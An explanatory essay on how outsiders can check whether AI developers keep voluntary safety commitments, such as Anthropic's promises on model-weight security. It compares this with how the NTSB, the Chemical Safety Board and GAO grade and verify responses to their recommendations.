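# Checking whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments, and what confidentiality hides

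## What it takes to know that a safety promise has been kept

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will do something, or refrain from doing it, when no law requires it to. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published many of these since 2023, including a set that leading companies agreed with the White House that year. Some public bodies have long issued recommendations, followed each one up, sometimes for years, and graded what the recipient did about it. No public body grades AI developers' commitments, so outsiders have to work out whether a company kept a promise from what it publishes and what a few invited reviewers are free to report.

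### A promise about model weights

Suppose a company says that only a few of its employees can access its model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a question. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would gain an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model, along with the benefit of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

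The most direct evidence for the promise would be the list of accounts with permission to read the storage where the weights sit, and the log of who has used that permission. The list may be incomplete, because an administrator who is not on it may be able to add an account, and an engineer who can run software on the machines that serve the model may be able to copy the weights from memory. If the company rents those machines, some of the cloud provider's staff may also have access. The company's security team can see most of this evidence, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement might see part of it, and a customer or a journalist sees none.

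In November 2025 an outsider tried to check a promise of roughly this kind, about how well Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, protects its model weights. Habryka (2025) published the attempt as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's published safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had promised strong protection against most thieves, but it excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka and the people he consulted took the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people. An Anthropic employee defended a broader meaning of "insider", which could include people at partner companies, and Habryka estimated that this meaning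 would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer wrote that the company applies the same protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. By Habryka's estimates, the broader reading excluded at least twenty times as many people as the narrower one, and nobody in the exchange produced a figure from Anthropic's records to settle the question.

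### Four questions

To ask whether a company kept its promise is to ask at least four things, and the answers can differ:

1. Did the company accept the action, that is, state that it agrees and will act?
2. Did it implement the action?
3. Can anyone outside the company tell?
4. Did the action work, in the sense of reducing the risk that prompted it?

Acceptance is easy to establish because it is a statement. A company that publishes its own commitment has already accepted it, so grading acceptance would add nothing. Implementation is harder to establish, partly because it has to last. A company that trims its access list in March may have let it grow again by October.

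Whether a company kept a promise is separate from whether outsiders can tell. A claim counts as verified when someone outside the company has examined evidence that shows it to be true, and as claimed when it rests on the company's word alone. It counts as undetermined when no available evidence settles it, though the company may well have kept the promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found too little public evidence, and acknowledged that a company with a zero may still have done the work.

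A company could cut its access list to five people and still lose the model weights to a thief who hijacks one of their accounts, so a short list doesn't show that its security is effective. The absence of a known theft doesn't prove much either, since a competent thief may leave no trace.

A company can also be wrong about itself. Filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on contractors' traffic before Anthropic noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its title. Anthropic then revised the risk rating it had published in February. That rating rested on a false belief about what the company's own systems were doing, though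 nothing here suggests it was insincere. An outsider who accepted the company's word would have made the same mistake. A reviewer who had sent a few forbidden test questions through the contractors' platform would probably have found the gap.

### Who writes the promise

In a recommendation, an outside body asks an agency or company to take an action, usually without power to compel it. A commitment comes from the company that has to keep it, which writes the text alone or negotiates it with a government. Both can concern the same action. For example, RAND advises AI organisations to reduce the number of people authorised to access model weights, and the White House commitments include a promise to limit that access to relevant personnel. Neither gives a number or a date. RAND has no stake in how generously readers interpret its advice, but a company that makes this promise does, and it also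 decides which personnel count as relevant.

Whoever writes a commitment also sets its deadline and the test of completion, which affects how it can be graded. An outside body can say when it expects a response and keep a recommendation open until it is satisfied, but a company can leave both the deadline and the test out of its own commitment. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point to a sentence in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. It is hard to imagine conduct that would breach that wording. They suggest if-then wording that names the condition under which the company must consult an expert. The White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues observe, specified neither what evidence would show completion nor any mechanism for monitoring, so the scorers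 had to devise their own criteria. A company with a low score can object, with some justification, that it never agreed to those criteria.

The company can also change the text of its commitment, whereas it can reject or ignore a recommendation from others but not edit it. In the exchange with Habryka, Anthropic's staff relied on a May 2025 revision that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard covers. The revision may have been sensible.

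One argument for loose wording is that companies know their own systems, and the right safeguard changes as those systems change. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic says that earlier editions of its policy listed specific required controls, and that it found those lists overly rigid. The employee who answered Habryka also doubted that so much detail was a good idea. They may be right about the engineering, but loose wording gives a grader less to check. Reasonable people will differ on whether the weights are "highly protected", but anyone with the records can find out whether a second employee approved each request for access.

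A reviewer can restore some of the lost precision. Homewood and colleagues describe how to break a general promise into controls, which are concrete measures that are either in place or missing. For the promise about weights, one control might be a written list of the roles that need access, and another might be removing a person's access within a day of a job change. The choice of controls is open to dispute, so it is best for the company and the reviewer to agree on them before the review starts.

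### The strength of different kinds of evidence

A company's own statement is the weakest evidence that it has done what it promised. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments describes its testing and names outside organisations that have worked on that testing, including the UK AI Security Institute. The names make the page a little stronger as evidence than a bare assurance, because a reader can ask those organisations whether the work took place.

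A detailed published document is better evidence. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including approval of access requests by a second employee, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic's own staff could contradict claims this specific, and readers can compare one dated edition with the next. But the company still decides what to include. The appendix omits the number of people who can obtain access, and a footnote on second-employee approval marks a passage that Anthropic removed. In the August edition, as ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so readers can't rule out a caveat on any of them.

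Records that an outside reviewer has read are stronger evidence still, because someone who did not write the claim has checked it against material the public cannot see. Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so that it could review the section of the February report arguing that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised the rigour of the analysis. When a reviewer is free to publish such criticism, there is good reason to take its favourable verdicts seriously. But the company usually chooses which records to hand over. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record, and that a reviewer who hopes for repeat business may be lenient.

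The strongest evidence comes from a direct test or inspection, in which the reviewer produces the result. This evidence depends far less than the other kinds on what the company believes about itself. A reviewer could extract the permissions list from the live system, then ask an employee who should have no access to try to open the model weights. RAND recommends a more demanding version, in which outsiders act as attackers. However, a test covers only the systems and days the reviewer picked, and many auditors lack the expertise to run one.

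Homewood and colleagues classify a reviewer's sources along similar lines, from structural ones such as organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to technical ones such as system logs and live tests. In their account, a reviewer gains confidence by moving along this sequence. Confidentiality mostly rises too, and they rate it low for organisation charts, medium for board minutes, and high for logs and live tests. One exception is that anyone can query a released model through its public interface. Outsiders can therefore test some promises about how the model behaves, but they have no comparable way to test a promise about who can copy its weights.

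### Reasons for withholding evidence

Companies often publish strong evidence only after redacting it, which means removing passages before release. In a risk report issued under the third version of its policy, Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justifies. The company lets its technical staff read the removed passages, and promises to show them to some outside reviewers and to ask those who review them whether the redactions are appropriate.

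Security is the strongest reason for confidentiality when the detail would help an attacker. A thief who knew the names of the people with access, for example, would know whom to bribe or deceive. Confidential review still carries a risk because the reviewer's own files become a target. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The security argument is weaker for less detailed information, since a thief probably gains little from learning that 80 people have access rather than 800. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about how companies secure model weights could undermine that security, but they found that at least one company had published enough to earn credit on each point they scored, which suggests that the others could say more.

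A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method or the design of a monitoring system fits this definition, but the fact that a control exists, or that a reviewer found it missing, fits less well.

Access logs and internal messages contain employees' names and conversations, but a reviewer can mask the names or report only totals. Privacy therefore limits how evidence can be presented but seldom justifies withholding all of it.

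Legal exposure is the reason for confidentiality that outsiders have most cause to distrust. Homewood and colleagues note that a review may show that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond, which could help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. The company then has an interest in suppressing the evidence that a grader needs. Its concern still has some merit, because if any candid finding can turn up in court, employees will write fewer of them, and a company may decide not to commission a review at all. Contracts and agreements with governments can also prevent a company from disclosing information it would otherwise be willing to share.

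Tiered disclosure eases part of the conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail, for example a summary to the public and the full report to a regulator. Technology companies already advertise security certificates while keeping the auditors' reports confidential. The arrangement depends on how well placed the reader with the fullest access is to check the company's claims, and holding public office does not by itself give someone that access. In 2026, the office of US Representative Casar sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered about security incidents. They included which models and what period Anthropic's own review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

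### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review is an outside examination of whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, if followed, would be good enough. Suppose a framework restricts access to the model weights to staff in certain roles. A compliance reviewer would compare the permissions list with those roles. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the restriction could stop a thief who had recruited someone in one of those roles. A company with an undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance review and still deserve to fail an adequacy review. METR's work on the February report was closer to an adequacy review, since METR judged an argument about risk rather than checking a list of promises. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a review from an audit, which they associate with legal obligations, more formal procedures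 and a higher level of assurance.

Nine cases follow. In the first two, American public bodies, the National Transportation Safety Board and the Government Accountability Office, track responses to their own recommendations. In the next two, Meta's Oversight Board and the privacy assessments of Facebook, outsiders try to check a technology company under confidentiality. The other five concern AI developers: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, compliance reviews inside the companies, the audit pledges of 2026, and California's law on published frameworks.

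## How the US transport safety board grades responses to its recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. According to its *Safety Recommendations* page, the NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. It addresses them to whoever is best placed to act, such as a government department, a manufacturer, an operator or a trade union. The Board can't compel recipients to act, but it can publish a grade for each response and keep the recommendation open until the recipient has done enough or the Board gives up.

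### Who has to reply

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to a Board recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt it in full, adopt part of it, or refuse. The reply must include a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The Board must then publish each recommendation and response in a free public database. The law does not require the Secretary to adopt a recommendation, so a refusal with detailed reasons complies with it.

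The Secretary's department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for handling NTSB recommendations. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and tell the department's leadership when they reach an impasse. The statute refers to refusal, but under the new order an agency is to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". That wording makes it easier for an agency to decline a recommendation without explicitly refusing it.

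A company has no such duty. One of the NTSB's standard letters reads "We would appreciate a response within 90 days", and the first tip in its guidance, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, is "Please respond." In the same guidance, the NTSB asks recipients to describe what they have done or plan to do, propose a timeline, and send an update at least once a year.

### What each grade means

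The Board's staff evaluate a response and its members approve the grade. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the grades as follows.

| Status | When it applies | What the Board is judging |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Every new recommendation starts here | Nothing yet |
| Open—Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the members have not approved the staff's evaluation | Nothing yet |
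| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once complete | A plan |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans a different action that would meet the objective | A plan |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disputes the need or offers an inadequate alternative, and the Board wants it to reconsider; also used for slow progress | A refusal, a weak plan or a delay |
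| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The completed action goes beyond what the Board envisioned | A completed act |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The completed action complies | A completed act |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | A different completed action meets the objective | A completed act |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and the Board sees no point in further discussion; also used for missed time goals | A refusal or a delay |
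| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Silence |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient's objection convinces the Board, or the recipient already complied or was the wrong one to ask | The recommendation itself |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the company has closed | Neither plan nor act |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation contains the necessary parts of the old one; variants add an acceptable or unacceptable grade | The replacement; in the variants, also the response |

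In an open grade, "acceptable" describes a plan, while in a closed grade it describes an action that the recipient reports as complete. A recipient with an open acceptable grade may so far have done nothing except write a letter.

Recipients sometimes propose their own grade. In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) told the Board about research on automatic braking and wrote that it "may consider" adding the systems to its car-rating programme once the research was complete. It then asked the Board to classify the recommendation as "Open, Acceptable Response". Saying that it "may consider" a change commits NHTSA to little, so it is useful that the Board, rather than NHTSA, decides whether the response is acceptable.

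The Board sometimes closes a recommendation because it has failed to persuade the recipient, so "closed" doesn't necessarily mean success. In July 2019 the Board announced eight closures (NTSB, 2019). Six were for acceptable, alternate or better action, and one was for a recommendation that a newer one had replaced. The eighth recommendation had asked the federal regulator of trucking companies to monitor how those companies manage driver fatigue. The Board closed it for unacceptable action, and its chairman called the outcome a lost opportunity.

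A grade can change while a recommendation is open. In an accident report adopted in February 2010, the NTSB (2010) changed the grade of two aviation recommendations, issued in 2005 and 2007, to "Open—Unacceptable Response". It closed four others as unacceptable and superseded, and replaced them with new recommendations. Two of those four dated from 2003, so someone who looked up only their replacements would see requests from 2010 and could miss the previous seven years.

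The duty to reply doesn't guarantee a satisfactory answer. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the Board found 11 of the FAA's responses to 33 recommendations unacceptable. One dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airline pilot 59 seconds before the collision. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, the FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a rule requiring the equipment, but it had completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing six more. The FAA may not have carried out all of the other 22 recommendations, since a plan is enough for an acceptable open grade.

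### A recommendation that Tesla did not answer

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The NTSB found that he had relied too heavily on the system, and that its design had allowed him to disengage from driving for a long period.

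The Board issued two recommendations to Tesla on 28 September 2017, according to a letter from Homendy quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*. H-17-41 called for safeguards that would confine the system to the conditions it was designed for. H-17-42 called for better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert one who is not. The text of H-17-42, reproduced in autoevolution's *NTSB Argues Issues With NHTSA's ADAS Crashes Data*, lists six recipients. Consumer Reports noted that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo replied by explaining their technology and their efforts to reduce misuse, while Tesla did not reply.

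On 23 March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a damaged crash barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 71 miles per hour, and the driver died. Tesla was a party to the investigation under an agreement with the Board. On 12 April, the NTSB (2018) revoked that status because Tesla had "failed to abide by the terms" of the agreement. On 1 March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot went under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The Board found that the crash was due in part to Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate and to NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying carmakers' safeguards, which the Board had asked it to do in 2017.

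The Board repeated both recommendations to Tesla in February 2020, as BloombergQuint's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators* recounts. On 25 October 2021 Homendy wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, with an invitation to "complete action on the safety recommendations" (Insurance Journal, 2021). The Associated Press report in Transport Topics, *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, confirms that Tesla had still not officially responded, four years after the Board first asked. On the NTSB's scale, an unanswered recommendation begins at "Open—Await Response". The Board can move it to "Open—Unacceptable Response" when it thinks the recipient is taking too long, a judgement much like the one in Homendy's letter.

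Tesla did change how its cars monitored drivers during those years. In June 2018 it released software that immediately warned a driver with no hands on the wheel in certain situations, such as when the car could detect no valid lane. In 2021 it began using cameras inside the car to watch for inattention, a measure the NTSB had called potentially good in 2017. Tesla's public position was that drivers must always pay attention. So the company may have carried out part of H-17-42 without ever accepting it. The Board has difficulty crediting such work because its grades depend on a response that explains what the recipient did and how that meets the recommendation.

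The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page gives 15 September 2024 as the closing date of a companion recommendation, which asked two trade associations to notify their members about safeguards. It gives no closing date for H-17-42. The underlying problem has also appeared in Ford's cars. After two fatal crashes in 2024, the Board found that Ford's monitoring system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recommended that Ford fix this in new vehicles and that NHTSA require effective monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

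### What the yearly figures count

In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations. It also closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. The acceptable closures equal 51% of the number issued and 88% of all 76 closures, but neither figure is the success rate of the recommendations issued in 2025.

Closure usually takes several years, so most of the 67 probably date from earlier years, while most of the 131 will close later, if at all. The two totals also differ because the Board counts a recommendation once when it issues it, however many recipients it has, but counts each recipient separately when it closes it. H-17-42 therefore added one to the total issued in 2017 and could add six to the totals closed in later years. The 88% also leaves out resistance under an open grade, which can last for years without counting among a year's unacceptable closures.

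Measuring success properly would require tracking each recipient of every recommendation issued in one year until all the recommendations closed. The nearest published figure is a long-run average. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that it had issued more than 14,900 recommendations and that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of them. About 1,200 were open at any given time. The average avoids the distortion of a single year, but the announcement doesn't define favourable action, and the agency is describing its own influence. Most recipients probably do something the Board approves of eventually, even though it has no power to force them. The NTSB average has no separate figure for companies, which have no legal duty to reply.

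### The Chemical Safety Board's deadlines

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidents involving hazardous chemicals and, like the NTSB, makes recommendations it can't enforce. Its grades are similar, but its published definition of an acceptable open response requires a written timetable. The NTSB's definition doesn't, although the NTSB asks recipients for a timeline.

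The CSB also sets time limits for replies. Under its *Recommendations Program* order, revised in June 2024, staff send a reminder if they receive no reply within 90 days. After 270 days, they propose that the Board grade the recommendation "Open—Unacceptable Response/No Response Received", and the members vote. If that grade stands for three years, staff review the recommendation again and may propose closing it as unacceptable. Another review follows five years after the recommendation was issued, though the order acknowledges that new regulations and laws can take longer. The NTSB's definitions mention time goals but don't state them.

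Under the CSB's rule, Tesla's silence would have reached the 270-day limit on 25 June 2018, more than three years before Homendy's letter. The grade would have given the public a dated judgement sooner, without anyone having to decide when to complain, though it wouldn't have forced Tesla to do anything.

CSB totals are easier to interpret because each recommendation has only one recipient. In May 2026, 116 of its 1,035 recommendations were open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). The 919 closed ones include refusals and recommendations that no longer applied, so the percentage closed isn't a success rate either.

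The CSB is more lenient about alternatives. Its public page describes an acceptable alternative as one that meets the Board's objectives, while the internal order also allows one that meets "a majority of the objectives". A reader relying on the public page could overestimate what a recipient had done.

### What counts as proof

Both boards can close a recommendation on evidence that the recipient supplies. The NTSB's definition of "Closed—Acceptable Action" begins "Response by recipient indicates", and under its guidance, recipients email their supporting documents. The CSB asks for "sufficient evidence or documentation", which may include policies, photographs of changes, copies of external audits, or official statements about what the recipient has done. Such statements may be only the recipient's own assurance. CSB staff can draw on other fact-finding and occasionally visit a site, but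 the order doesn't require an inspection before closure.

How much this matters depends on the action. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, after part of its tail control system came apart. The NTSB asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, for two changes to its maintenance manual and a warning to operators about unapproved seals, and it closed all three recommendations in April 2026. Anyone who reads the new edition of the manual can see that the company made the changes. A copy of the warning proves that the company sent it, but doesn't show whether any operator found and removed an unapproved seal.

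The NTSB also gets evidence by investigating later accidents. After the crashes in Mountain View and Delray Beach, its investigators could study recorded data from Tesla's cars without waiting for the company to answer the 2017 letter. This check does not depend on what a recipient chooses to report, but it comes only after someone has been hurt and covers only the products that crash. According to an older version of the NTSB's *Status Definitions* page, the Board does no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations. A closed grade is therefore a judgement that the recipient did what the Board wanted, not a measure of how much safer the result was.

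Grading on documents is still much better than leaving them unread. Developers of automated vehicles can voluntarily send NHTSA reports on their own safety, but NHTSA does not evaluate them. The NTSB found that many of these reports lacked meaningful safety or technical information, and recommended that NHTSA require and assess them.

Some of the best proof that a recipient has acted on a recommendation may be proprietary, so the CSB tells recipients to mark anything they consider confidential and explain why. Staff evaluations stay internal, but the CSB publishes a summary of each change of status that its members approve. The public therefore learns the grade and some of the reasons for it, while the company's documents can remain private.

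The NTSB is more open by default because the law requires it to publish responses. But that requirement is in a section about the Secretary of Transportation, and it is less clear whether it covers companies' replies. The Board asks for supporting documents, and its guidance does not explain how to protect trade secrets in them. This matters to companies such as Tesla, which wanted to keep its response to NHTSA's Autopilot investigation secret, according to a document NHTSA posted hours before Homendy's letter became public. A company with the same concern could send the NTSB a vaguer reply, or none, without legal penalty.

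## How the US Government Accountability Office confirms that agencies acted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress, which created it in 1921. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it made 1,833 new recommendations with the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Like the NTSB, GAO can't compel anyone to carry out a recommendation. But it has a legal right to see an agency's records, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agency chooses to send.

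### The right to see records

Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs for an audit. According to GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018), these records include drafts, internal memos, classified files, and proprietary business data. Laws that protect trade secrets from public release either don't apply to GAO or make an exception for it. GAO doesn't have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see records it is legally entitled to.

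If an agency delays handing over a record, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who then has 20 days to provide it or explain why not. If the record still doesn't arrive, the Comptroller General reports the dispute to the President, the Attorney General, Congress and others. After another 20 days GAO can sue, and anyone who defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

To block such a lawsuit, the President or the White House budget director must certify that the record falls under the freedom-of-information exemption for either internal deliberations or law enforcement. They must also certify that showing it to GAO could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the government's operations. If the lawsuit is blocked, auditing standards require GAO to disclose the gap in its report and adjust its findings if necessary.

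GAO can ask for the records behind an agency's letter, interview the officials responsible and inspect the site. An agency could still keep quiet about a record that GAO doesn't know to ask for, but it has much less control over the evidence than a company does when it replies to the NTSB.

In return, GAO must keep an agency's information as confidential as the agency's head must. It doesn't release other organisations' records to the public, and refers anyone who asks to the organisation that produced them. Members of Congress can see GAO's working papers once a report is public, subject to legal and privacy limits. This is a form of tiered disclosure in which the reader with the fullest access has a legal right to that access.

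GAO has narrower powers over private companies than over federal agencies. It can sometimes obtain information from contractors and others that receive federal money, but a public safety promise alone wouldn't entitle it to an AI developer's access logs.

### From agreement to proof

Before publishing a report, GAO asks the agency for its position, usually giving it 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft. GAO expects a single position on how far the agency agrees, with reasons for any disagreement. It typically prints written comments in an appendix. If the agency disagrees, GAO also states its own view. Readers can therefore see whether the agency accepted a recommendation before anyone claims to have implemented it.

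GAO then lists the recommendation as open in a public database. Within 60 days, the agency must send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of what it has done or plans to do. Starting from this statement, GAO staff discuss progress with officials, obtain supporting documents, and do enough work to verify that the agency is taking the recommended action. They also check, as far as possible, whether the action is producing the desired result.

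A recommendation stays open until GAO marks it "Closed-implemented" or "Closed-not implemented", according to GAO's *Recommendations* page. If the agency has done only part of the work, GAO may describe the recommendation as partially addressed, but it remains open. GAO can close a recommendation as implemented when the agency has taken the recommended action or met its intent in another way. The only other reason the protocols give for removing a recommendation from the database is that changed circumstances have made it irrelevant. The NTSB, by contrast, can close a recommendation because it sees no point in arguing further.

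One example from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the Secretary of Defense, shows how much proof GAO wants before it closes a recommendation. In 2015, GAO recommended a sustainable operating schedule for Navy ships based overseas, and the Defense Department agreed. The Navy had approved a revised schedule by October 2020, but the recommendation was still open in 2025 because GAO wanted the Navy to make a sustainable schedule part of its formal plans and supply data showing that ships followed it.

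In 2021 GAO recommended that the Navy address the causes of sailors' fatigue. The department agreed, and a Navy survey identified workload and uncomfortable mattresses as the two leading causes of poor sleep. By October 2024 the Navy had told all ships to replace their mattresses during maintenance. The recommendation was still open in June 2025 because GAO wanted the Navy to finish replacing the mattresses on every ship and to address its staff shortage. If GAO had accepted the order as proof, it would have credited the Navy with replacements that might take years to happen.

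The last example concerns delays in ship maintenance, which the Navy agreed to include in its planning. It had supplied some evidence of progress by May 2024, but a year later it had provided nothing more, and GAO left the recommendation open. A right to demand records doesn't guarantee prompt updates, and GAO's staff probably can't pursue all of the more than 1,300 recommendations then open at the Defense Department alone.

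An open recommendation therefore doesn't prove that an agency has done nothing. GAO uses the label both when an agency hasn't acted and when it is planning to act, according to GAO's explanation as reproduced in Targeted News Service's *GAO Reports*. GAO also notes in many entries that it will update them once it confirms what the agency did, so an agency may have finished the work and still have an open entry. The agency has to prove that it acted, which is sensible when it holds the records and can produce them.

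### What the 77% rate measures

In January 2026 GAO reported that recipients across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the next letter to the Secretary of Defense, repeats that figure and gives the Defense Department's rate as 67%. This method avoids the main problem with the NTSB's yearly totals, because GAO takes the recommendations from a single year and counts how many of them recipients have implemented.

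The other 23% may include refusals, unfinished work and recommendations that later events made irrelevant, so it doesn't show how many recommendations agencies refused. Some recommendations are also carried out after the five years are up. In July 2025 Congress tightened the approval of experimental projects in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026), this fully addressed a recommendation from January 2008.

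Comparisons with earlier rates need care because GAO switched from a four-year to a five-year measure in fiscal year 2025. In November 2023, GAO reported four-year rates of 75% for the whole government and 69% for the Defense Department (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2024 edition). The additional year could account for all of the government-wide increase. The Defense Department's rate fell by two percentage points despite the extra time to act, so the result is slightly worse than it looks. But the two rates cover different recommendations, and the later set may have been harder to implement.

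GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives another 77% figure, which measures something else. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully or partially addressed 1,662 of 2,148 recommendations on duplication and cost savings. These recommendations date from 2011 onwards, so recipients had had anywhere from months to 15 years to act. They had only partially addressed 124 of the 1,662. Excluding those leaves 1,538, or about 72% of all the recommendations.

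GAO reports its implementation rate as a measure of its own performance. It also estimates that it has returned an average of $116 a year for every dollar invested in it over the last ten years. Its own staff decide when a recommendation counts as implemented, so lenient grading would make GAO look more effective. The Navy examples are somewhat reassuring, because GAO could have closed at least two of those recommendations based only on an approved schedule or an order to buy mattresses, but it didn't.

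### The Defense Department's shrinking list

GAO designates some open recommendations as priorities, for example because they could save large amounts of money or eliminate fraud. Since 2015 it has written to the heads of selected agencies about them. Congress can add pressure by holding hearings, withholding funds or writing a recommendation into law, according to GAO's *Priority Recommendations* page.

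In May 2025 the Defense Department had 79 priority recommendations. Over roughly the next year it implemented 17, while GAO removed priority status from 16 others and added 7 new ones:

79 − 17 − 16 + 7 = 53

The list of priority recommendations shrank by about a third, from 79 to 53, but the department had implemented only 22% of the original 79. Even if it had implemented none, the list would have fallen to 70, because GAO removed priority status from more recommendations than it added to the list.

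A recommendation can lose priority status and remain open with none of the work done. GAO doesn't explain in its 2026 letter why it downgraded the 16. It may have decided that other problems were more urgent, or that the department had done the most important part of the work. In 2025 GAO enclosed an account of the work remaining on each of the 79 recommendations, but the 2026 letter covers three broad areas and refers readers to the online database for the rest. To find out what happened to the 16, a reader would have to look up each one.

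Meanwhile, the total number of open recommendations to the department rose from 1,359 in June 2025 to 1,567 in July 2026. The total rises whenever GAO makes new recommendations faster than it closes old ones, so the increase doesn't show that the department slowed down. But a reader who saw only the priority list would think the department's backlog was shrinking.

Two other departments show that the length of the list is only loosely connected to the work done. The figures for the State Department come from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* for that department (2026), and those for Veterans Affairs come from Legis1 (2026), a news service covering Congress.

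| Department | Priority items in spring 2025 | Implemented | Lost priority status | Added | Priority items in 2026 | Share of original items implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 79 | 17 | 16 | 7 | 53 (July) | 22% |
| State | 13 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 9 (September) | 46% |
| Veterans Affairs | 29 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 30 (May) | 7% |

The Defense and State priority lists shrank by similar proportions, but State implemented about twice the share of its original items, over a slightly longer period. The Veterans Affairs list grew, although the department implemented 88% of its recommendations overall, compared with 67% at Defense. Priority recommendations may be harder than most, so a department can handle ordinary ones efficiently and still make little progress on its priority list.

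### Recommendations the public can't see

GAO publishes the status of its recommendations in a public database, but its protocols exclude any recommendation that the agency considers classified or sensitive. GAO leaves decisions about how secret its reports are to the agencies whose information it used, and asks them to review the draft. An agency can therefore keep its progress on a recommendation from the public by classifying the recommendation, though this doesn't hide the progress from GAO.

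The public may still learn that a secret report exists. In 2015 GAO began publishing the titles of restricted reports issued since 30 September 2014. Their product numbers end in C for classified information, or in SU for restricted but unclassified information. Free Government Information, a site about access to government documents, points out that the list omits reports whose titles are classified and reports that focus on a single intelligence agency.

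Many of these reports also have a public version, according to GAO's *Restricted Reports* page. GAO produces it by removing the secret material after the agencies have reviewed the text. If a recommendation appears in the public version, GAO can presumably track it openly. But if only the title is public, outsiders can't tell how many recommendations the report contains, or whether the agency agreed with them or acted on them. Readers with the right security clearance and a need to know can obtain the full classified report.

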